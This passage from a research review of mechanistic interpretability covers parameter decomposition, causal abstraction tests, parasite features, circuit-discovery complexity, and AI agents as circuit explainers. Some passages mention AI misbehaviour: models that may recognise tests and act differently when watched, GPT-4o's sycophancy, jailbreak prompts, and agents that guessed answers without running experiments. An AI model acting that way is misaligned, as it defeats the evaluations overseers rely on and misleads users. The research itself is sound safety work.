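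The decomposition is far from perfect. The original model's loss is 2.71. Running only the components that count as important raises it to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cut-off, a level the original model reached after about a tenth of its training. More worryingly, some combinations of supposedly unimportant components matter a great deal. The adversarial search found masks that changed the output by a KL divergence of 0.83 after 20 steps and 40.2 after 320.

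### How far the method has scaled

In a May 2026 post, the team called parameter decomposition more or less ready for "models people care about" (LessWrong (Curated & Popular), 2026). The published results are still well short of that. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) described the four-layer model in July as the largest that anyone had fully decomposed, and no larger one seems to have followed.

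Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed part of a 12-layer model's weights by looking only for the components that it uses on chosen inputs and leaving the rest as one undivided remainder. The inputs were two lines of Python code, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which the model completes with "np" and "pd". They picked two pairs of components and swapped what the two components in each pair write. The edited model gave "pd" for numpy and "np" for pandas, and its predictions on most other text hardly changed. This is good evidence that the components are real, because training had not optimised for such a swap. But Vigouroux and Sharkey acknowledge that short memorised phrases are easy cases.

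In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) relaxed the requirements so they could work with much larger models. Each of their components turns on and off together with a feature of the activations, and during training they check the output of the matrix itself instead of the model's final output. To test how readable the components were, they asked a language model to find the odd one out among five texts, four of which activated the same component. On one matrix of Gemma-2-2B, the language model was right 62 percent of the time with their components, and 20 percent of the time, no better than chance, with components from the method of Bushnaq and colleagues.

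| Study | Largest model | What it decomposed |
|---|---|---|
| Bushnaq and colleagues | 4 layers, 28 million parameters without embeddings | All attention and MLP matrices |
| Vigouroux and Sharkey | 12 layers, 85 million parameters without embeddings | The components used on two prompts |
| Cao and colleagues | Qwen-3-8B, about 8 billion parameters | One matrix |

The last row differs from the first in more than scale, because Cao and colleagues dropped the requirements that the components add up to the weights and that unimportant ones be removable in any combination. They did so after finding that these requirements had mixed or negative effects. But meeting them is the main reason to think a component belongs to the model and is not just a convenient description of its behaviour. An odd-one-out test can show that components are readable, which is useful, but it can't replace that evidence.

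### What would settle the choice?

*MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for representations of concepts, proposes two standards for shapes. A representation should be complete, meaning that all the information about the concept can be read from it, and exclusive, meaning that nothing unrelated can be read from it. The circle of days, for example, would have to contain everything the model represents about the day without also revealing the speaker's mood. The second standard is needed because a large enough region is always complete. Even a shape that met both standards would describe only what the model stores, so supporters of shapes as the basic parts would still have to find the weights that act on it.

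Parameter decomposition would have to find the same components each time. When Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the four-layer model from different random starting points, the best matches between the two sets of components had average cosine similarities of only about 0.5, according to Vigouroux and Sharkey. The 2025 study did find the right components from different random starting points in the toy model with five arrows. The decomposition would also have to withstand stronger adversarial searches, although nobody knows how much stronger. Bushnaq and colleagues note that demanding complete robustness could rule out good explanations, because a search can add up tiny amounts of noise from parts that are hardly in use. They also acknowledge that they have not yet explained how components interact at the neurons' non-linear functions, where much of the computation happens.

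The two proposals overlap. A matrix that rotates the circle of days by one step has rank two, so a decomposition into rank-one components needs at least two of them to perform the rotation. Both are in use whenever the model performs it, and someone who labelled them separately might never notice that together they mean "tomorrow". Bushnaq and colleagues have a procedure for grouping components but rarely used it, because most components could be interpreted on their own. One commenter on the LessWrong version of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* suspects that the method would struggle to separate several circuits in one layer if all of them were in use on every token.

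Perhaps no single unit suits the whole network. Balsam expects researchers to use something like block-sparse featurizers for the residual stream, parameter decomposition for attention, and the existing neurons for MLP layers, which he considers fairly sparse and tractable already. This fits the architecture well, because the residual stream has no privileged basis, attention can spread one job over several heads, and the MLP's non-linear function acts on each neuron separately. But in the toy network with 100 functions and 50 neurons, single neurons were the wrong unit even inside an MLP, so researchers can't choose the unit for each part from the architecture alone. Most of the evidence for all three units also comes from Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools.

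A mixed account would have to show how its parts connect. Cao and colleagues made a start by scoring how well the direction one component writes matches the direction another reads. In the Mary-and-John circuit, they found components that detect the repeated name and pass that information to later heads, without giving the method a description of the circuit. But researchers already knew this circuit well, and finding an unknown one would be a harder test.

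## How can we tell a true explanation from one that merely fits?

An explanation of a network usually consists of a simple algorithm and a claim about which activations hold the algorithm's variables. Many different algorithms can give the same answers as the network, so matching its answers isn't enough. Researchers therefore change the activations and check whether the network's answers change as the explanation predicts.

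### Swapping an intermediate sum

Suppose a network adds three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*, and a researcher thinks it computes *a* + *b* first and then adds *c*. Ordinary inputs can't show whether this is right, because adding *b* and *c* first gives the same total. But the researcher can run an experiment:

1. Run the network on 4, 5 and 7, and record the activations that supposedly hold the intermediate sum, which is 9.
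2. Run the network on 1, 2 and 3, but overwrite those activations with the recorded ones.
3. Change the intermediate sum in the algorithm from 3 to 9 in the same way, and compare the two outputs.

The algorithm now gives 9 + 3 = 12. The network's output depends on what the activations really hold:

| What the swapped activations hold | Network's output |
|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| *b* + *c* | 1 + 12 = 13 |
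| The whole total | 16 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 |

This kind of swap is an interchange intervention. If *f*(*x*, *x*′) is the network's output on input *x* with the chosen activations taken from its run on *x*′, the explanation claims that

*f*(*x*, *x*′) = *a*′ + *b*′ + *c*

for every pair of inputs. When a network and an algorithm agree in this way for all the algorithm's variables, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. In practice, researchers test a sample of pairs and report the share that agree, known as interchange intervention accuracy. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, showed that the same framework covers many of the field's methods, including path patching and sparse autoencoders.

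If the intermediate sum has no neurons of its own, researchers look for an alignment map, a reversible function φ that transforms a layer's activations so that the sum has its own entries. They apply φ to the layer's activations from both runs, swap those entries, and apply the inverse of φ before the network continues. A training procedure can search for a φ that makes the swaps change the output as the explanation predicts, and researchers usually restrict the search to rotations.

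Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes the related test that Gao considers stricter than his own. It treats an explanation as a claim about which activations one can replace without changing the network's behaviour. If some activations in a network that adds *a*, *b* and *c* hold only *a* + *b*, a researcher can replace their values from the run on 1, 2 and 3 with those from the run on 0, 3 and 8, where *a* + *b* is also 3. The output should still be 6. If the activations held *b* + *c* instead, the output would be 1 + 11 = 12, and the explanation would fail. A vague explanation can pass easily, though, because someone who says only that everything matters has named no activations to replace.

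Both tests require a hypothesis. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* acknowledges that researchers who test the wrong hypotheses may miss the real structure. A more serious problem is that wrong hypotheses can pass the tests.

### Many explanations can pass at once

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied networks small enough to check almost every possible explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates, such as "either input, but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

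They ran every possible circuit in the network on its own, and 85 computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates and found an average of about 536 per circuit. Starting instead from two algorithms for XOR, they looked for places in the network that could hold the algorithms' intermediate steps. They found 159 placements with perfect interchange accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

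This gives over 45,000 explanations, but the total is a little misleading. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they describe the same algorithm in different neurons, and some of the circuits may differ only by a connection that hardly matters. The success of two different algorithms is harder to dismiss.

Larger networks made the problem worse. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, although the effect levelled off after four gates. This gives some reason to hope that large models, which do many things with the same neurons, have fewer alternative interpretations. XOR also has only four basic inputs, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail.

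The evidence from language models is mixed. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) took groups of neurons in trained models from three families and tested every subset of each. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that a model can have several circuits that share few parts but reproduce the same behaviour. This is partly because there are so many possible circuits. A network with only 30 connections has over a billion subsets of connections, so some very different subsets will produce nearly the same output. If the model's top answer leads by a clear margin, small differences in output won't change it.

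Having several explanations is a problem when they all describe the same network and tests can't distinguish them. Separate networks, however, can behave the same way and still work differently. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) trained 30 recurrent networks (networks that read a sequence one step at a time) to track whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. All 30 were always right. The smallest set of units that carried the answer in at least 90 percent of swaps had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one, so the explanations of these networks should differ too.

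### Two pathways that do the same job

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a smaller example of how a test can accept a wrong explanation. A network copies its input, 0 or 1, into two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1.

When a researcher sets either A or B to 0, the other still gives the right output every time. Sufficiency tests, such as Gao's circuit metric, measure only whether a circuit can produce the right output without the rest of the network, so they can accept A, B or both together. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't decide between A and B, and it rules out the only complete explanation, which includes both.

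We can identify the true explanation by changing one component at a time. When the input is 1, setting A to 0 leaves the real network's output at 1 because B still works, but an explanation that contains only A predicts 0. Only the explanation that contains both components correctly predicts the result of every such change.

The choice of experiment matters here too. Removing A or B alone from a working run has no effect, so a researcher who only removes components one at a time would conclude that neither matters. Restoring either one in a run where both are off brings back the output, so restoration reveals both. The Mary-and-John circuit had backup heads like these, so the example is realistic. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that when components work in series and each needs the others, removal finds all of them but restoration finds only the last. Since researchers don't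 know the arrangement in advance, they need both experiments.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

Alignment maps create another way to go wrong. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if φ can be any reversible function, one can match any algorithm for a task to any network that performs it. They restrict the swaps to values that real inputs can produce, as researchers normally do. The proof has five assumptions:

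- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- At every layer, there are activations that would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each of the algorithm's variables its own, with at least one to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answer on every input.

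These assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues show that the second almost certainly holds for transformers with random weights, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory, but language models seem able to produce every token in practice.

The proof works because the map can carry out the algorithm itself. Every input produces different activations, so the map can identify the input from them. It can then calculate *a* + *b*, put the result in one entry, and keep everything else it needs in the others. After a swap, the inverse map receives a sum of 9 and a *c* of 3. It only has to return activations that lead to an output of 12, which the third assumption guarantees exist. This would work even if the network added *b* and *c* first.

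The theorem does not cover untrained networks, because they don't give the right answers, but Sutter and colleagues tested them experimentally. They used the Mary-and-John task and an algorithm that checks the order in which the names occur. With a flexible enough map, models with random weights reached 100 percent interchange accuracy. A model with 410 million parameters started to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps. The most flexible map had near-perfect accuracy at every stage of training, so its accuracy clearly wasn't a measure of anything the model had learned.

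The problem did show up in one check, where accuracy was low on test sentences with names that were not in the map's training data. The map had apparently learned facts about particular names instead of a general way to read their order. Proving that a suitable map exists also doesn't prove that training will find it. In one experiment on a small network, accuracy for one of the three algorithms stayed at around 50 percent even with a flexible map, probably because the map was still not flexible enough.

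### Are linear maps safe?

An obvious reply is to allow only linear maps, which can rotate or stretch the activations but can't look up an answer for each input. In the same experiments, linear maps did much worse on untrained models, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own. But linear maps might miss variables that a network stores in a more complicated way. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known confirmed case of such a variable in a trained large language model, although researchers had found one in small recurrent networks. The circle of days does not count, because a linear map can isolate the plane that contains it.

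But linear maps can also mislead, as the adding network shows. Suppose one layer has a neuron *t* that holds the whole total and a neuron *m* that holds *a* + *b*. The output copies *t* and does not depend on *m*, so the network never uses the intermediate sum. Now suppose the linear map turns (*t*, *m*) into (*m*, *t* − *m*).

For 1, 2 and 3, the pair (*t*, *m*) is (6, 3), which becomes (3, 3). For 4, 5 and 7, it is (16, 9), which becomes (9, 7). Replacing the first entry of (3, 3) with the 9 from (9, 7) gives (9, 3). The inverse map turns this back into *m* = 9 and *t* = 9 + 3 = 12, so the network outputs 12, as the false explanation predicts. The same happens for every pair of inputs, so more data would never reveal the mistake. Setting *m* to zero would reveal it, because doing so never changes the network's answer.

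Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, found the same problem in real language models. A parasite feature combines a direction that distinguishes the inputs with an unrelated direction that changes the output. To produce one deliberately, they invented a false rule of English in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, as in "The woman next to the counter are". They searched a billion-parameter model for a feature that follows this rule and found one. Swapping it strongly shifted the model's choice between singular and plural verbs. The search used a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of just two dimensions. Rotations alone were much less successful, but the paper proves that they can also produce parasite features under stricter conditions.

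Their other main example is more worrying than the rule about verbs, which nobody would believe, because researchers had seriously proposed it. When Llama-3.1-8B adds 27 and 64, it might have a variable that records whether to carry a one. Replacing its value with the value from 18 + 11, where there is nothing to carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Using their map, they found a feature that usually had this effect. But when they removed the two dimensions it used, the model's accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent. This is strong evidence that addition doesn't normally depend on the feature, but it isn't proof, because models can compensate for missing parts, as Sutter and colleagues acknowledge.

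They also showed that the same signal could change answers by amounts other than ten. This is probably the more useful check, because if the explanations "carry the one" and "carry the seven" both pass, passing is poor evidence for either.

### Comparing with a random network

Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem, although their usual scores measure something different. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with randomised weights. Some copies kept the original embeddings, and others had those randomised too.

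Heap and colleagues scored 100 randomly chosen dictionary items from each autoencoder. A language model read a written description of each item and judged whether highlighted tokens activated it. The detection test for neurons was similar but used whole passages. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped. Small random models scored noticeably lower than trained ones, but the gap narrowed with size. Several measures of reconstruction were also similar between trained and random models.

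A random network can score well because an item active only on the word "Tuesday" is easy to describe. Random layers scramble a token's embedding, but they do so in much the same way each time, so the token remains recognisable. In a further control, Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random embedding every time it occurred. The scores dropped almost to chance, which supports this explanation.

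Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models when they measured how many different tokens activate an item. In trained models, items in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as expected if the model were building more abstract concepts, while in random models they mostly still responded to only one or a few. The paper therefore concludes that a high average score can't show that an autoencoder has found something the model learned, not that autoencoders never find such things.

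A random network is a good baseline because it has the same architecture and receives the same text, but has learned nothing. Any result that looks equally good in the trained and random networks probably comes from the text, the architecture or the method. The random directions that Tigges and colleagues used in their study of neurons serve a similar purpose within a trained model. A random network would not expose the false rule about verbs, because that feature depends on real knowledge of gender and number, which a random network lacks. To expose it, researchers also need a false algorithm.

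### Does it matter if there are several explanations?

Another proposal is to prefer the shortest explanation. This helps most if the length includes the alignment map. "Add *a* and *b*, then add *c*" is short, but a map with a separate entry for each input is enormous, so together they explain very little. It is hard to decide how much extra length a gain in accuracy justifies. Sutter and colleagues note that researchers spent years arguing over the same question about probes and never settled it. Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a circuit that gives a completely different explanation, and in their experiments simplicity did not narrow the candidates to one.

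Perhaps we don't need to choose a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues take this possibility seriously and compare it to classical mechanics, which has two standard formulations that describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Physicists use whichever is more convenient.

This works only if the explanations agree about everything we want to use them for. In the network with two pathways, "A does it" and "B does it" predict the normal output equally well. But an engineer who relied on either explanation to switch off the behaviour would disable only one pathway, and the other would still produce it. That failure would be serious if the behaviour were helping with a cyberattack.

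Competing circuits often disagree in this way. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that swapping the examples used to find a circuit for others with the same meaning can produce a substantially different circuit. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) considers a company that submits a circuit analysis to a regulator. It varied seven choices that a careful analyst could reasonably make in more than one way, and found that the circuits changed with the choices and weren't interchangeable. If each choice had only two options, there would be 128 defensible analyses, and the company could submit whichever it preferred.

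### What a standard would have to fix

The simplest remedy for that kind of selection is to settle the choices before anyone sees the results. A standard would have to specify which maps are allowed and why, and which new inputs the explanation must handle. For the adding network, these inputs might include larger numbers than any used to find the map. The standard would also have to specify the controls, including a random network and at least one algorithm known to be false, and the margin by which the proposed explanation must beat them.

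Telling a true explanation from one that merely fits would require several kinds of intervention, because each can miss some errors. Swapping activations between inputs exposes an explanation that gets the intermediate steps wrong, but parasite features can make a wrong explanation pass this test. Removing components can reveal those features, but it can also make a necessary component look useless if another one backs it up. Testing components together as well as separately helps with this problem.

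The harder decision is which differences between explanations count. We could reasonably treat two circuits as the same explanation if they behave alike under every permitted intervention, even if they use different neurons. But someone who wants to edit the network needs to know which neurons to change. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that exact agreement between a network and an algorithm under matching interventions may not show where the network represents each variable. Explanations used for editing would therefore have to meet a stricter standard than those used for prediction.

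Even with a well-chosen standard, researchers must still decide how many combinations to test. *Same behavior, different mechanism* tested all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential attention heads in GPT-2 small on 2,048 pairs of prompts. The model's full set of 144 heads has about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets, and GPT-2 small is tiny compared with current models.

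## Is a full explanation within reach of computers and people?

A huge number of candidates doesn't by itself make a search hard. A network with 100 candidate parts has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ subsets, any of which could be the circuit behind a given behaviour. A computer that tested a billion subsets per second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all. But a list of 100 names can be ordered in about 10¹⁵⁸ ways, and a computer can alphabetise it in an instant because it doesn't have to check most of those orders. The search for circuits might have a similar shortcut.

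### Which questions about circuits are hard?

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) looks for such shortcuts using complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. The paper considers networks made only of MLP layers and treats each neuron as a part.

One question is whether some set of at most *k* neurons, working alone, gives the same output as the whole network on a known input. This question has been proved NP-complete. A proposed circuit is easy to check by running the network once without the other neurons. But no known algorithm always finds such a circuit in a running time that grows only polynomially with the network's size, and most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists.

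The question is even harder if the circuit has to match the network on every possible input. Even checking a proposed circuit is difficult, because it might fail on an input that nobody has tried, and a network with 100 yes-or-no inputs has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible inputs. Adolfi and colleagues think this difficulty partly explains why some circuits look faithful on a test set and fail elsewhere.

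Even if researchers accept a circuit slightly larger than the smallest one, no efficient algorithm can, under standard assumptions, guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or within whatever percentage the user chooses. Allowing the algorithm occasional errors or restricting the question to shallow networks doesn't change this.

Other questions are easier:

| Question | On known inputs | On all possible inputs |
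|---|---|---|
| Which small set of neurons can produce the behaviour alone? | Intractable | Harder still |
| Which small set of neurons changes the output when removed? | Intractable | Intractable |
| Does the output survive the removal of any few neurons from a chosen group? | Tractable if the group is small | Tractable if the group and the number of inputs are small |
| Which circuit works alone and has at least one neuron known to be essential to it? | Tractable | Unknown |
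| Which neurons respond to one set of examples and not to another? | Tractable | Unknown |

A simple procedure answers the fourth question by removing neurons one at a time until the output changes. The neurons that remained just before the last removal form a working circuit, and the last neuron removed is essential to it. With 100 neurons, this takes at most 100 runs, provided that removing all of them would change the output. But the procedure doesn't show whether the circuit needs its other neurons. For example, if the first removal changes the output, the circuit it finds is the entire network.

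One well-known automated method also removes components one at a time and keeps each removal that has little effect. Adolfi and colleagues argue that methods like this are well suited to the fourth question but unlikely to solve the first. This would explain why automated tools often find useful circuits that include unnecessary parts. The last question in the table resembles the one researchers ask when they label neurons, so labelling a whole model may be feasible even if finding its smallest circuits is not.

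The intractability results describe the worst case. They show that any efficient algorithm would fail on some networks, but not that it would fail on the networks people train. Satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a list of logical conditions can all hold at once, is NP-complete, yet software for it works reasonably well in practice. Adolfi and colleagues point out that researchers could translate the circuit question for known inputs into a satisfiability problem and use the same software.

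Trained networks might also have structure that makes their circuits easier to find. Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against this, because existing methods often disagree with one another or find unfaithful circuits. But a poor method can fail on an easy problem, so this evidence isn't decisive. The difficulty also depends on the choice of parts. If researchers could describe a behaviour using 20 larger parts, there would be only about a million subsets to test. The proofs rule out an efficient method guaranteed to work on every network, so anyone who wants a guarantee will have to show what makes circuits in trained networks easier to find.

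### Can a person hold the explanation?

Even if a computer found every circuit in a model, someone would still have to understand them. A reply to Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that nobody could understand them all. If full understanding means being able to answer any question about a model without delegating it to another system, a person would have to know everything the model has learned about the world. Models learn much of the world's detail, which is more than any human can learn.

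The commenter thinks people also can't reach the weaker goal of answering any single question perfectly, given plenty of time to look up the relevant parts. Suppose the question is whether a model will ever recommend taking two particular drugs together. Even a researcher who completely understands the mechanism that warns against the combination can safely answer "no" only if nothing else in the model can override it, for example when the user asks for a poem. A perfect answer to one question therefore requires showing that all the parts that seemed irrelevant don't change it.

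The remaining option is to accept good but fallible arguments. The commenter used to be more optimistic about these, but now thinks self-repair and negative heads make them hard in practice. Self-repair happens when other parts of the model compensate for one that researchers have removed, as the backup heads did in the Mary-and-John circuit. Negative heads lower the score of an answer that other heads promote.

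A made-up example shows how both can mislead. Suppose head A adds 3 to the score of the right answer, and a negative head responds by subtracting 1, so the total is 2. When a researcher removes A, the negative head stops subtracting, and a backup head adds 1.5. The score drops by only 0.5, a sixth of A's contribution. Adding up the effects of removing parts one at a time would therefore be misleading, and there are too many combinations of parts to test them all.

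This argument is strong against understanding by one person but weaker against understanding by a group. No engineer knows every detail of an airliner. Specialists each understand a section, and they can combine their knowledge because the designers controlled how the sections affect one another. Nobody did this for a trained network. A group could divide the work only if researchers found parts they could study separately, and self-repair shows that this may be difficult. The commenter still supports most of the research that Gao favours, partly because it seems more likely to apply to very different future AI systems.

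### Explanatory optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, worry about a different obstacle, which is that a model may use concepts people don't have. People could learn some of these with effort or a good translation, but others might be "alien concepts", which matter to the model's computation but no human could ever understand. If a model relied heavily on alien concepts, more memory or staff wouldn't help.

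They call the hope that this is not so the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, "everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence" is "human-understandable" if the intelligence has "implicit explanatory knowledge within some explanatory complexity class". The weak form covers only most of the important behaviour. The idea comes partly from computer science, where any general-purpose computer can simulate any other if it has enough time and memory. Similarly, people with enough time, good explanations and suitable tools might be able to understand any intelligence of the same class.

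Ayonrinde and Jaburi present the principle as a conjecture and say they offer no arguments for its truth. They leave the "explanatory complexity class" undefined, so nobody can test the principle yet. If the class turned out to contain only what people can understand, the principle would be trivially true.

Even the strong principle would not answer the reply to Gao, because every part of a model could be understandable without anyone having time to understand them all. Similarly, a very slow computer can in theory run any program, but it might take longer than the age of the universe. Just reading the labels of the 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs for one token would take more than three days at one label per second.

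A less detailed explanation would be easier to store and understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a maximally precise explanation would include a lot of noise, and that the right level of precision depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who wants to monitor or steer a model may need much less detail than someone who wants to guarantee its behaviour.

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, responds to sceptics who think that faithful explanations of complex systems must become too complex to be useful. He points out that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up on explaining. The comparison is encouraging, but it supports a more modest goal than full explanation, because biologists have made great progress without fully explaining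 even one animal.

Potts also rejects the view that engineers can do without theory, and gives examples of interpretability leading to better models. One is the discovery of induction heads, which helped researchers improve state space models, an alternative to transformers. But he had no comparable example from safety. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed it from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knew, nobody used a circuit to find or fix the problem.

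### Can AI agents do the work?

Explaining a circuit has usually taken several researchers a long time. AI agents, which are language models that can plan experiments, write and run code, and respond to the results, might do it much faster. Agents can describe individual neurons, and they have begun to explain how the parts of a circuit work together.

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) measures how well language model agents explain circuits, using 84 small circuits with known answers. The circuits come from short programs that other researchers had converted into transformers. One program computes what fraction of the letters so far are "x", so "c, x, a" gives 0, 1/2, 1/3. An MLP layer detects each "x", and an attention head in the next layer combines the results.

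The agent receives the circuit and a few examples of inputs and outputs. It examines one component at a time, forms a hypothesis about what the component does, and tests it by changing the component's activity. If the test refutes the hypothesis, the agent tries again, up to three times in total. Finally, it assigns each component one of five general roles, describes what the component does, and infers the task of the whole circuit.

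| Model running the agent | Correct roles | Description score (0 to 1) | Correct tasks | Code that ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The role scores are less impressive than they look, because 72 of the 163 components have the same role. An agent that always chose that role would be right 44 percent of the time. The circuits are also tiny, averaging about two components, and the agent did not have to find them.

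Khan and colleagues found that the three strongest models usually based their hypotheses on what they had observed, but were weaker at testing them. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but nearly half of its code failed. Claude's tests were often incomplete, though its code usually ran.

An agent can also reach the right answer without testing it properly. When Khan and colleagues removed the testing stage, GPT-5.4's task accuracy fell by only 3 percentage points, though Gemini's fell by 14. They also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, without telling it what procedure to follow. It identified the task as often as their own agent did, but it intervened on the model in only 15 cases. In four cases it never loaded the model and guessed from the examples.

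Guessing is less likely to work on a large model with many misleading clues. Khan and colleagues tried three of the agents on a circuit of ten components that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. Human raters judged eight of Claude's descriptions correct, six of GPT-5.4's and only one of Gemini's. Gemini's descriptions scored highest on the small circuits, but here it often described a component as causing the answer just because the component's activity was related to it. One circuit doesn't establish which model is best, but the result shows that success on the small circuits may not carry over.

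### The cost, and who checks the results

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent's explanations of six published circuits with those of human experts. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.1, averaged 14.2 tool calls per component, for example to look at an attention pattern or replace an activation. At that rate, one pass over a million components would take about 14 million calls. This is a lot of computing, but it grows in proportion to the number of components, while a search through their subsets grows much faster.

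Despite its extra work, the agent matched the experts only about as well as a single prompt that gave the same model a fixed set of experimental results. Haklay and colleagues think this comparison undervalues the agent because it scores only the final answer, not how well the agent tested that answer.

Errors also add up across a circuit. If an agent explains each component correctly 80 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, it has about a 0.3 percent chance of explaining all 26 heads of the Mary-and-John circuit correctly. With 99 percent accuracy, the chance would be 77 percent. All these agents ran on models from 2025 and early 2026, so newer ones may be considerably more accurate, but someone would still have to measure that.

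Published explanations are a poor standard for grading an AI agent's explanations, because the models involved may have memorized them. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the Mary-and-John circuit without giving it any data, it listed specific heads and their functions from memory. GPT-5, which graded the explanations, also showed signs of having memorized the circuit. Mixing random values into the experimental results hardly affected the agent's accuracy until the random values made up more than 70 percent of the mixture. The agent might have relied on memory, or it might have detected the pattern despite the noise.

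The experts can also be wrong. One paper described a head in a small model as attending to the previous token. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this, so Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts and found that the head attended most to the previous token in only 42 percent of cases.

They therefore propose a check that doesn't require an expert. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. Groups of heads are scored from −1 to 1, with a high score if swapping heads within a group changes the output less than swapping them between groups. Across five tasks, random groups averaged between −0.28 and −0.18, the experts' groups scored between 0.02 and 0.21, and the agent's averaged between −0.13 and 0.07. The check tests whether the heads belong together, but not whether the agent has described their job correctly.

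Another approach is to have AI check the research. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes a checker that runs a study's code instead of just reading the write-up. Its judgements largely agreed with those of human experts, but much less so when it could not run the code. On average, studies failed 60 percent of the checks on whether the code worked properly and 27.3 percent of those on consistency. Such a checker can catch careless work, but it might approve a parasite feature, because the code for finding one can work properly and give consistent results.

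People could check a random sample of the explanations. If they found no errors in 300, they could be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of all the explanations were wrong. In a set of a million, that would still allow almost 10,000 errors, any of which might concern a rare but dangerous behaviour. Sampling also works only if people can judge the explanations in the sample. If an explanation is too subtle for that, they can test its predictions or ask another AI system to review it. They might then have good reason to trust the explanation, but they would not understand the network in the sense meant in the reply to Gao.

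## Can an explanation vouch for behaviour that no test has shown?

The usual way to measure how often a model does something harmful is to run it many times and count the failures. If the failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*, so after *n* trials without a failure, a developer can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. Ruling out a rate of one failure in ten million with that confidence takes about 30 million trials without a failure. A model that failed at that rate and answered a billion requests a day would fail 100 times a day.

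The formula also assumes that the trials resemble real use. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) gives reason to doubt this for highly intelligent systems, which may not be fooled by situations designed to tempt them into misbehaving. If a model recognises these situations as tests, 30 million trials without misbehaviour show only how it behaves when it suspects it is being tested.

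An explanation of how the model works might do better than testing, because a mechanism can apply to inputs that nobody has tried. Whether it does better depends on where the explanation came from.

### Explanations fitted to ordinary text

Researchers usually work out what a neuron or a dictionary item does from a large sample of text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (November 2026), testingthewaters asked which prompts and documents Goodfire had used for its claims about readable neurons. The post argues that people want interpretability mainly to anticipate surprising behaviour, so an explanation should predict what a model does in new situations. A simple test is whether the explanation tells us more than we could learn from reading the prompt alone.

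The post suggests trying the explanations on several kinds of unusual input:

- patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself
- random words strung together
- "glitch" tokens, which can make a model behave erratically
- system prompts and other documents that developers emphasise late in training
- malicious prompts, including jailbreaks, which try to get around a model's safety training

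It reports no experiments, so it doesn't show that Goodfire's explanations would fail on these inputs. But Anthropic's transcoder captured almost nothing of the scrambled-spelling request described earlier, which is a reason to worry that they might.

An explanation fitted to samples may be wrong about inputs too rare to appear in them, just as a test can miss those inputs. To avoid this, researchers would have to derive the model's behaviour from its weights.

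### Compact proofs

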